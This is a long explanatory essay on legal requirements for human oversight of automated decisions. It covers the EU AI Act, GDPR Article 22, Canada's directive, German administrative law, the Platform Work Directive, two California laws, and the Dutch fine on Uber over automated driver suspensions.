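Suppose a logistics company receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs and buys recruitment software to sort them. The software works much like the system that Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues studied with a bank for *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). It extracts qualifications and experience from each CV, compares them with the job description, scores the applicants and shortlists the top 100. Recruiters read the shortlist and choose whom to hire. The software vendor is the provider, and the logistics company is the deployer.

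Software that assesses job applications is high-risk under the EU AI Act even if recruiters make the final choice. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission takes the view in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it cannot change what the system is for. By contrast, an employer avoids the GDPR's Article 22 restrictions on solely automated decisions if recruiters meaningfully assess every application.

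A narrow exemption covers systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks. In Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the lawyers Nance and Evans say that software for scheduling interviews or extracting data from CVs may qualify, but software that ranks candidates does not. A vendor can't avoid this limit by selling the extraction and ranking software separately. The Commission would assess the programs as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way.

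An employer can become a provider without writing any software. If the logistics company's recruiters use a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, the company takes on the provider's duties because it is using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. The same happens if it puts its own brand on a vendor's recruitment system. A small firm that uses a chatbot to avoid paying for specialist software may also become responsible for designing the human oversight.

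### What the provider and the deployer owe

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the provider's duty, which is to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For instance, a vendor can foresee that busy recruiters will never look at the 900 applicants who missed the shortlist, so it should take that into account in the design.

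Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates the 2026 amendments, banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

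The logistics company must also tell applicants that it uses the system, even if the system only assists the recruiters. This goes further than the GDPR's duty to tell people about solely automated decisions. Before using a high-risk system on its existing staff, for example to evaluate their performance, the company must inform them and their representatives. Member states can give workers more protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

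Neither article entitles a rejected applicant to have the overseer look at her file. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer in some cases, but an applicant who wants a human to reconsider her application has to rely on the GDPR.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

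First, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, so that they can detect faults and unexpected results. The vendor might tell the logistics company that it tested the software mostly on CVs in English and German, and that the scores are less reliable for other languages. It might also show how the make-up of the shortlist changes from week to week. A recruiter could then notice if applicants from vocational schools disappeared from the shortlist after an update, which she could hardly do by reading one CV at a time.

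Second, they must be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias. The vendor could hide each score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, or display a warning next to the score. Hiding the score probably does more to keep her judgement independent, but the provision mentions only awareness, so a vendor could argue that the warning is enough.

Third, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. In many recruitment systems, for example, the score measures how similar a CV is to the job description, so an applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement may score higher without being more suitable. A recruiter who sees a score of 80 may wrongly assume that the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well.

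Fourth, they must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the recruiters, this has to include adding someone to the shortlist. If the software displays only the top 100 applicants, they can remove one it wrongly included but cannot restore one it wrongly rejected, and wrongful rejection does the applicant more harm.

The fifth ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". That phrase suits machinery, such as a robot arm, better than recruitment software. In recruitment, it could mean that the software stops sending rejections but keeps all the applications, so that recruiters can continue by hand. If stopping the software also locked recruiters out of the files, few would press the button during a hiring round.

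### Two people for a biometric identification

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires people to check each result. It identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with those in a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

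Suppose cameras at a stadium compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned supporters, and other laws permit this. The system produces 50 false matches in a season, and each guard who checks a match misses one error in five. With a single guard, ten innocent visitors are turned away. A second guard whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would reduce this to two. But the number stays near ten if the same close resemblances deceive both guards. The same happens if the second guard merely trusts the first, which is why the word "separately" is important.

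The exception to the second check covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force can't drop the check just because it is short of staff. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 reduces this risk for systems that search recordings after the event. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, so at least one person has to be involved.

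### What follows from a breach

The first check comes before the sale, when the vendor must assess whether the software meets the Act's requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark and register it in an EU database. Vendors of recruitment software carry out this assessment themselves. *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, confirms that the procedure does not involve a notified body, an independent assessor approved for such work. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require a notified body.

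The procedure consists mainly of checking documents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements and checks that its development process matches that documentation. None of these steps expressly requires a trial to count the mistakes recruiters catch while using the software.

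If a provider has reason to think that a system it has sold does not comply, it must take corrective action, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists among the provider's duties. Depending on the fault, the provider must repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. For example, if the logistics company discovers that the software marks down women who took parental leave, it must stop using the software and inform the vendor and the responsible authority without undue delay. As Article 26 is worded, this duty does not arise if the problem exists only because the company ignored the instructions, but the company has then broken its duty to follow them.

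Both companies risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the European Union's *Article 99* (2024). The maximum is €60 million for a group with a turnover of €2 billion, and normally €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but are still fairly small. If the company with a turnover of €100 million is a small mid-cap, its maximum is therefore €3 million. Member states can also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

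Different authorities may supervise the software vendor and the employer that uses the software. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises the vendor if the vendor, or another company in its group, developed the general-purpose AI model on which the software runs. A national authority remains responsible for an employer unrelated to the vendor. An investigation into why nobody noticed a fault might then need both authorities, with the AI Office examining the software's design and the national authority examining the employer's staffing.

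### The new dates and the missing guidance

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The start date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of product legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

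The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold, so if the vendor lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to other employers in 2029 without meeting Article 14. The exemption applies to all "operators", including deployers, so those employers would not have to comply with Article 26 either. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

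The exemption's effect depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update recruitment software often, and a new scoring model would probably end the exemption, which gives vendors a reason to delay improvements. Article 22 GDPR has no such exemption, so it will still apply to the decisions that employers make with older systems.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the Act. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Data Protection Report counted three drafts open for public comment in May 2026, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. It noted that most of the others were still in preparation.

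The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) covers only whether a system is high-risk and leaves the requirements to later guidelines. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects those later guidelines must cover. It set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with product legislation, but set none for the guidance on oversight. Vendors that want to sell compliant software in December 2027 are designing it now, and they have to decide for themselves what effective oversight means.

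### How Article 14 differs from Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if no person took a meaningful part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, even if they never see most of its decisions.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | A high-risk AI system | A decision with a significant effect on a person |
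| Who must comply? | The provider, through design; the deployer, through staffing | The controller |
| Must a person assess every case? | No, except for remote biometric identification | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Can human involvement take the organisation outside the rule? | No | Yes, if it is meaningful |
| Can a rejected applicant demand human review? | No | Yes, if the employer relies on contract or consent |

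The logistics company has to satisfy both Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act. Its software rejects 900 applicants whose CVs no recruiter reads. Those rejections are solely automated and need an exception under Article 22, however well the company supervises the software. Article 22 would not apply if recruiters carefully read all 1,000 applications, but the vendor would still breach the AI Act if nobody could stop the software or understand its scores.

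Baum and Laux argue that well-organised supervision under the AI Act may protect people better than requiring a person to approve each decision. They say the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR requires only such an approver, and someone who approves every decision unread would still qualify. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene.

This comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets good supervision against bad approval. Data protection authorities do not accept rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement, so the approval step they require is better than the one in the argument. Supervision can also be perfunctory, for instance if a manager has a dashboard and never opens it.

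A fairer test gives both methods the same working time. Suppose 45 of the 900 rejections are wrong and the company has 15 hours to check them before sending them out. A recruiter could read every file for one minute. If she catches a fifth of the errors at that speed, she saves nine applicants. Or she could read a random sample of 90 files for ten minutes each. The sample will contain four or five errors on average, and if she catches 80% of them, she saves three or four applicants. Reviewing every case is therefore better if the errors are unrelated.

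The result changes if many errors share a cause. Suppose 30 of the 45 applicants used the same CV template, and the software misread its dates and treated them as having no work experience. The recruiter has about a 92% chance of recognising at least one of these errors in her sample. With ten minutes for each file, she may also work out what went wrong. If she does, she can hold back the rejections and have the vendor correct the fault, which protects all 30 applicants and everyone who uses the template in future.

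However, the recruiter who reads every file for one minute would catch about six of these 30 errors. If she noticed that they had the template in common and had the power to stop the software, she could save the same people. Supervision helps in this example because the supervisor has time to look for causes and authority to halt the system, not because 810 files go unread. The example therefore supports adding supervision to individual review more strongly than it supports replacing individual review with supervision.

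Baum and Laux themselves point out two weaknesses of supervision. An overseer has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from making the decisions, and she gets less practice at the task she is supposed to judge. After a year of watching a dashboard, a recruiter may be worse at recognising a good CV. There is also no agreed measure of when a system is "safe enough", so it is hard to say whether the supervision has worked.

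One proposal is to divide oversight into layers. One person would check individual decisions, another would look for patterns across them, and a third would verify compliance with the law. This would help where a recruiter has to both approve decisions and oversee the software. A recruiter who has to fill 20 jobs by Friday has an incentive not to stop the software, whereas a colleague outside the hiring team does not have that conflict.

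### Criticisms of the oversight duty

One criticism is that "as appropriate and proportionate" is too vague. The phrase qualifies all five abilities, and Article 14 does not specify how much understanding or control is enough. Some flexibility is justified because a system that can injure a patient needs a faster stop mechanism than one that ranks CVs, and a detailed rule for both would suit neither. But the vendor of recruitment software decides what is proportionate and then assesses its own compliance. Until standards or guidelines exist, an authority that disagrees has little to rely on beyond the word "effectively".

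Attempts to make the duty verifiable can easily turn it into a check of paperwork. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translated the Act's requirements into methods that an assessor could use. They distinguished controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Their seven methods for human oversight are all controls, including confirming that an operator can take over, assessing whether operators can supervise the system and ensuring that it keeps secure logs, whereas their methods for technical robustness include stress tests and simulated attacks. A vendor could pass every oversight check without knowing whether a recruiter has ever caught an error. Trials with planted errors, like those described earlier for fraud reviewers, would show whether recruiters catch them.

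Another criticism is that the vendor has to make effective oversight possible but can't control how the employer staffs the task. The vendor may design the software for recruiters who spend five minutes on each application, and the employer may then give one recruiter 1,000 applications a week, which would take about 83 hours at that pace. The employer must provide "necessary support", which can reasonably include time, but the Act sets no maximum workload and expressly preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

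The vendor has some influence through its instructions, which the employer must follow, and through the software. It could recommend a daily limit on files or make the software pause when someone approves 40 in a minute. But employers buy such software to save labour, so a vendor that insists on slow reviews may lose customers to competitors.

Employers may also assume that oversight is not their responsibility. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. If the vendor relies on the employer's recruiters to be attentive and the employer relies on the vendor's stop button, both may have documents describing oversight while nobody at either company is watching the results.

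The vendor may not understand the system well enough itself. Punzi and colleagues examined recruitment software that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score applicants. The vendor must ensure that the finished system complies, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, in which case it can't pass that information on to the employer. A recruiter may then have the training, time and authority to override a score but no way to find out why the model gave it.

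## Decisions that only a person may take

Some laws require a person to make particular decisions. They are stricter than the AI Act, which on its own allows recruitment software to reject 900 applicants whose files nobody reads, as long as someone can supervise the software. France introduced such a rule for court rulings in 1978. More recent rules cover government decisions, the suspension of platform workers, dismissals and refusals of medical care. An organisation cannot get around these rules by obtaining the affected person's consent or by offering a review afterwards.

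### Canada's four impact levels

Several governments, including those of France, the US and Canada, restrict their own use of automation. France limits self-learning systems. Canada grades each system by risk and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two of four levels.

The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The Secretariat oversees how federal departments are run, and the directive instructs those departments but is not an act of Parliament. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments it describes to 24 June 2025, after the directive's fourth review.

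According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to software that contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. The directive covers even a program that only summarises a client's file for an officer, which Colorado's act would exempt. But it binds only about 97 federal institutions, and the Canada Revenue Agency is not one of them, so it does not protect taxpayers. It also exempts national security systems and software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because applying such a criterion takes no judgement.

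The department determines a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions give a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Another 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks.

Suppose a department wants software to assess applications for a disability benefit and refuse the weakest ones. The last column of the table gives invented scores for this system.

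| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 22 | 13 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can be explained, whether it learns in use | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The type of decision and the service concerned | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last | 52 | 32 |
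| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 55 | 27 |
| Total | | 169 | 96 |

The benefit system scores 96 out of 169, or 57%. Level I runs up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV from 76% up. The system is at level III, so an officer must make the final decision on every application.

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15% from its raw score, which can change this result. The benefit system's score stays at 96 with 50 mitigation points but falls to 81.6, or 48%, with 62. That puts it at level II, where the software may refuse applicants without an officer's involvement.

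Departments earn mitigation points for consulting experts, checking their data, keeping audit trails and setting up an appeal process. These measures may well prevent some wrong refusals, but they do not ensure that a person reads each application, so an applicant might find it hard to accept that they can remove the requirement for a human decision. The deduction removes that requirement only for systems with a raw score between about 87 and 99. Below that range a system is at level II anyway, and above it the deduction is too small to bring the system down to that level.

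Departments also score their own systems, and a lower level means less work for them. The instructions tell a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option, so on risk questions, not knowing counts as low risk. However, the department must repeat the assessment before it starts using the system and must publish the final results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible answer.

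### A Canadian system that could only approve

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), an assessment by Canada's immigration department, shows how much the impact level depends on what software is allowed to do. The department had two tools for sorting work permit applications from people already in Canada. The tools could find that a routine applicant was eligible, but could not find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. They used rules written by staff, without machine learning.

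The department added four points because the stakes of the decisions were very high, and four more because the tools made assessments that required judgement. But it added only one point each for the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, reasoning that the tools could not refuse anyone. The raw score of 52 put the tools at level II under an older version of the questionnaire. On the current scale, 52 points would be 31%, which is also level II, although the questions have since changed.

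Level II allowed decisions without direct human involvement, but IRCC still had officers make the final decision on every application. When a tool had confirmed that an applicant was eligible, the officer only had to check admissibility, such as whether there were security concerns, before deciding. The software had already decided much of the case. This does little harm if the software can only help the applicant. If it could also find people ineligible, an officer might formally make the final decision to refuse someone without having examined the reason for it.

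The department tried to keep the tools from influencing officers. It trained them not to rely on the sorting, and its user manual described the categories as administrative and not as an indication of an applicant's risk. The British visa tool described earlier labelled applicants by risk, which is more likely to influence an officer. The Canadian department also checked whether officers reached the same positive findings as the tools. This check is informative only if officers do not know the tool's result, because otherwise they may agree with it out of automation bias.

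In the assessment, the department answered that the algorithm was not a trade secret and would not be difficult to explain, so neither answer added points. But it also said the rules might not be made public, to protect the integrity of the immigration system, which would make it hard for an applicant sent to the slower manual process to find out why.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a system that organises work on benefit claims 30 points and level I, at the lower end of the scale.

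### Germany's limit on discretion

Under German law, whether a person must take part depends on the type of decision. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, covers administrative acts, which are binding decisions by an authority in individual cases. An authority may issue one entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

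Software may not decide a case alone if the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion if the law lets it choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. For example, a city may usually decide whether to let a café put tables on the pavement, and it has to weigh the owner's interests against those of pedestrians and neighbours. An authority has a margin of assessment if courts review only to a limited extent its judgement of whether a condition is met, as when an examiner assesses an answer. Software may register a car alone, because German road traffic law permits automated registration and an owner who meets the conditions is entitled to it.

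The justification is that a decision without discretion has one correct result, which anyone can check against the statute. Discretion requires somebody to consider what is particular about the case, because rules written in advance can't account for circumstances their drafters did not foresee.

However, a decision without discretion can still depend on disputed facts. A program may correctly apply the rule that only residents qualify for a permit and still refuse a resident whose address is out of date in the register. Section 24 of the same act addresses this problem by requiring an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of relevant facts that a person reports and that the automated procedure would not detect. In practice, the form needs a field for such facts, and somebody has to read them.

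German tax law allows tax offices to issue fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in the tax return's field for additional information. Only those who know what the field is for can use it this way, but they can have a person handle their case before the decision, which the GDPR's right to request human intervention does not guarantee.

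Section 35a does not govern tax or social security, two of the areas in which German authorities make the most decisions, because each has its own rules on automation. The social security rule resembles the one for tax and does not mention discretion. Section 35a is an ordinary statute, so parliament can depart from it in another law. The section works mainly as a default that requires parliament to decide openly if it wants software to exercise discretion.

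Canada instead counts the need for judgement as one part of a system's score. It added four points to the score of the work permit tools, less than a tenth of the total. A system whose decisions require judgement can therefore remain at level II and decide without a person if its other scores are low enough. The German rule is easier to apply and harder to manipulate, but it takes no account of harm. It would require an official to decide whether a café may put tables on the pavement, and might permit software alone to withdraw a benefit that someone lives on, provided the law left no choice.

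### Suspending a platform worker

Couriers and drivers who find work through an app lose their job when they lose access to their account. Disputes over such suspensions have already reached the courts, notably in the Uber cases. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, responds to the spread of management by software. Its preamble (Council of the EU, 2024) states that automated monitoring and decision-making made labour platforms possible, and acknowledges risks to employment and working conditions.

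Article 10(5) of the EU Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take "any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the contractual relationship or the account" of someone who performs platform work, and any other decision of equivalent detriment. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, so a platform cannot justify automated suspensions by arguing that it has too many couriers for its staff to consider each case.

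The rule is demanding because it covers suspensions. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her. The platform may not let software block the driver, even as a precaution until the office opens, because the block is itself a suspension. It needs an employee on duty who can decide. A large platform can afford this, but a small one may struggle, and a delay in blocking the driver could put other passengers at risk.

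"Equivalent detriment" is harder to interpret. Software could leave a courier's account open but offer her so few orders that she earns almost nothing. This would reduce her income about as much as a suspension, and a court could well treat the software's decision as equivalent. But the software changes the number of offers all the time, for reasons such as the weather and how many couriers are working. The courier would have to show that the platform had reduced her offers in particular, and she cannot see what it offers to others.

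The platform must also give the courier written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. She can also discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. These rights go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, which sets no deadline for human intervention and does not expressly require written reasons.

Member states must turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, so a country without an implementing law in early October 2026 was not yet in breach. Countries may give workers more protection than the directive requires.

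A courier's rights after the deadline depend on where she works. Suppose her country passes its law in June 2027, but software suspends her account in January 2027. She cannot enforce Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive against the platform, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. She can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly, and ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. She may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but none of these options is likely to restore her account quickly.

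### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must corroborate its output with other evidence.

If warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded no activity for three hours, the employer may not act on the recommendation alone. Under a rule that required only a human decision, a manager could open the scanner's log, see the three-hour gap and confirm the dismissal. But the log contains the same information as the recommendation, so it hardly corroborates the case for dismissal. A colleague or the worker herself could explain that the scanner was broken or that a supervisor had sent her to another task.

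The duty to corroborate arises only if the employer primarily relies on the system, and it is unclear when an employer does. An employer could claim that a supervisor's opinion counted for more than the software, even if the supervisor formed that opinion by looking at the software's weekly rankings. The phrase "primarily relies" raises the same problem of proof as the test in *SCHUFA*, because a dismissed worker rarely knows how her manager weighed the evidence.

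Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The bill, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have placed a similar restriction on discipline and dismissal. If an employer relied primarily on software for such a decision, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant information. The bill would also have required employers to give written notice of the automated systems they used in a wide range of employment decisions, and to let workers request the data behind a disciplinary decision.

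Newsom agreed that employers could misuse such systems, but objected that the notice duties would cover even the most harmless tools and that the restrictions on employers were too broad. An employer with scheduling software might have had to notify its entire staff even if no jobs were at risk. But a dismissed worker who does not know about the software has no reason to ask whether her manager corroborated its output.

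SB 947's rule on sole reliance covers discipline and dismissal, so it does not stop software from rejecting a job applicant. The state's privacy regulations still apply to hiring software, with the exception described earlier.

### Refusals of medical care

Another Californian law, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025 to health insurers that use software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may decide that a treatment is unnecessary.

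Suppose a surgeon requests 20 physiotherapy sessions for a patient after a knee operation, and the insurer's software predicts from earlier patients that 12 will be enough. Approving all 20 automatically could harm only the insurer. But the software may not reduce the number to 12, because that would modify the care. A qualified professional has to consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. She may live alone and have to climb four flights of stairs, which the average of earlier patients would not reflect.

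The act also bars the insurer from basing the software's assessment solely on data about a group of people. The software must take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This protects patients in a way that requiring a human decision does not, because the reviewer starts with a better recommendation.

The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves simple requests in seconds and sends the rest to physicians, patients whose requests go to a physician wait longer. It would be unreasonable to count every such wait as a delay caused by software, since without the software everyone would wait for a physician. But patients would have a stronger case if the insurer's software sent requests for expensive treatments to a queue with too few reviewers.

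The act requires a physician only for decisions about medical necessity. An insurer may refuse a claim for other reasons, such as an expired policy or an exclusion for cosmetic surgery, without a physician's confirmation. Some refusals involve both kinds of reason. For example, whether eyelid surgery is cosmetic may depend on how far the lid obstructs the patient's sight, which is a medical question even if the insurer presents it as one about the policy.

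Many Californians with insurance through their job do not benefit from the act. If an employer pays its employees' medical costs itself and uses an insurer only to administer the plan, federal law generally prevents the state from regulating that plan.

### What the reservation secures

Requiring a person to decide has some value even if that person usually agrees with the software. An identifiable employee is responsible for each decision, and a court can ask her for her reasons. The organisation also has to employ enough people to make the decisions, which limits how many it can make.

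A rule that only a person may take a decision is weak unless that person must assess each case. If a platform's software recommends 600 suspensions a day, one employee can click through them at 30 seconds each, but spending ten minutes on each would take about 13 employees. The cost of the extra staff would give the platform a reason to reduce doubtful recommendations.

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive does not specify how carefully a person must consider a suspension. Another paragraph of the same article requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing their work. The Polish job centre staff, who feared having to explain their corrections, lacked that assurance. But the directive protects only the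 people responsible for oversight and evaluation, who need not be the ones who decide on suspensions. National legislatures could extend the protection to both groups.

Section 35a has a similar gap, since it applies only to acts issued entirely by automatic means. If an official approves the software's proposal to refuse the café its tables, the section does not apply. General administrative law still offers some protection, because an authority with discretion must exercise it, and a German court can overturn a decision if the official did not weigh the circumstances at all. The café owner can look for evidence of whether the official did so in the written reasons, which must normally set out the considerations behind a discretionary decision. Standard paragraphs supplied by the software could make this evidence unreliable.

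SB 1120 is the most explicit about what the decision-maker must examine. A physician who refuses treatment without opening the patient's record has not considered the patient's medical history, so the refusal breaches the act even though a qualified person signed it. An investigator could check for this by comparing the time of each refusal with the time the physician opened the file. SB 947 instead requires corroborating evidence, but only if the employer relied primarily on the system. A manager's agreement with the software does not count as corroboration.

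The 2023 text of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required "specific human intervention points" and a final human decision at levels III and IV, but did not describe how the officer should decide. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, proposed that at these levels people review the software's outputs for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. It also proposed that refused applicants learn how officers had used the output. An applicant would have more to contest if the explanation identified what the officer had considered besides the score.

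The draft would also have departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to find and correct faults. This fits the EDPS's view that oversight is only as good as its design and everyday practice, and that riskier processing needs more formal and robust checks. If officers at a benefits office never override a refusal but applicants win a third of their appeals, the department has good reason to suspect that its officers are accepting the system's refusals without properly checking them. The comparison takes little work because the department already has both figures, but it misses everyone who was wrongly refused and did not appeal.

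## How the limits have been enforced

Almost all enforcement so far has been under Article 22 of the GDPR. The oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act do not apply until December 2027, so no company can yet have breached them, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with California and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. Article 22 has applied since May 2018, but the largest fine for breaching it came only in August 2026.

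### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts. According to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026), only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers to the United States.

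The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint also concerned both what Uber told drivers about their data and Uber's transfers of those data outside the EU. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European head office in Amsterdam. It dealt with those two subjects first, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 and €290 million in July 2024.

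Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked an account if it detected possible fraud, such as a detour that raised the fare or trips a driver accepted without meaning to complete them. It also blocked drivers temporarily for low ratings and, the authority found, permanently if the ratings stayed low. "There was no human assessment here," the authority said in a statement that Paganini (2026) quotes in *When the Algorithm Fires You*. Since nobody had reviewed these cases, the authority did not have to decide how careful a review must be. It considered the effect significant because a blocked driver immediately lost all income from the platform. It also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making the decisions.

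Reports differ on the dates. The authority's statement gives 2018 to 2022. Sterling, who had read the decision for Reuters, gives the same period in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. DutchNews and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* give 2020 to 2022. The longer period is safer to use because it comes from the authority itself.

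Uber disputes part of the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. DutchNews reports that Uber said it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, though the wording may be the reporter's. The Next Web expects the appeal to test this disagreement.

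Even if Uber wins on permanent deactivations, it still has to defend the temporary ones. It could argue that a short block has no significant effect. The Amsterdam district court accepted a similar argument in March 2021, in a case about a driver whose access Uber had soon restored. A driver loses little income from a two-hour block on a quiet day, but a two-week block may leave her unable to pay the rent, and she does not know at the start how long a block will last.

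### How the authority arrived at €825 million

The GDPR caps fines for this kind of breach at 4% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The €825 million fine was 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. The Dutch regulator has not said how much of it is for the automated decisions and how much for the failure to inform drivers.

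The maximum fine is based on the company's turnover in the year before the decision, not in the years of the breach. A company that grows during a long investigation therefore faces a higher maximum, which reduces what it can gain from delay.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. According to Sterling, the company counted 126 drivers in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. If they were the only drivers affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one of several years and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, which is what the French drivers had complained about. The authority has not published a total, so it is hard to judge whether the fine fits the harm, although the authority may also consider how large a fine is needed to deter a company of Uber's size.

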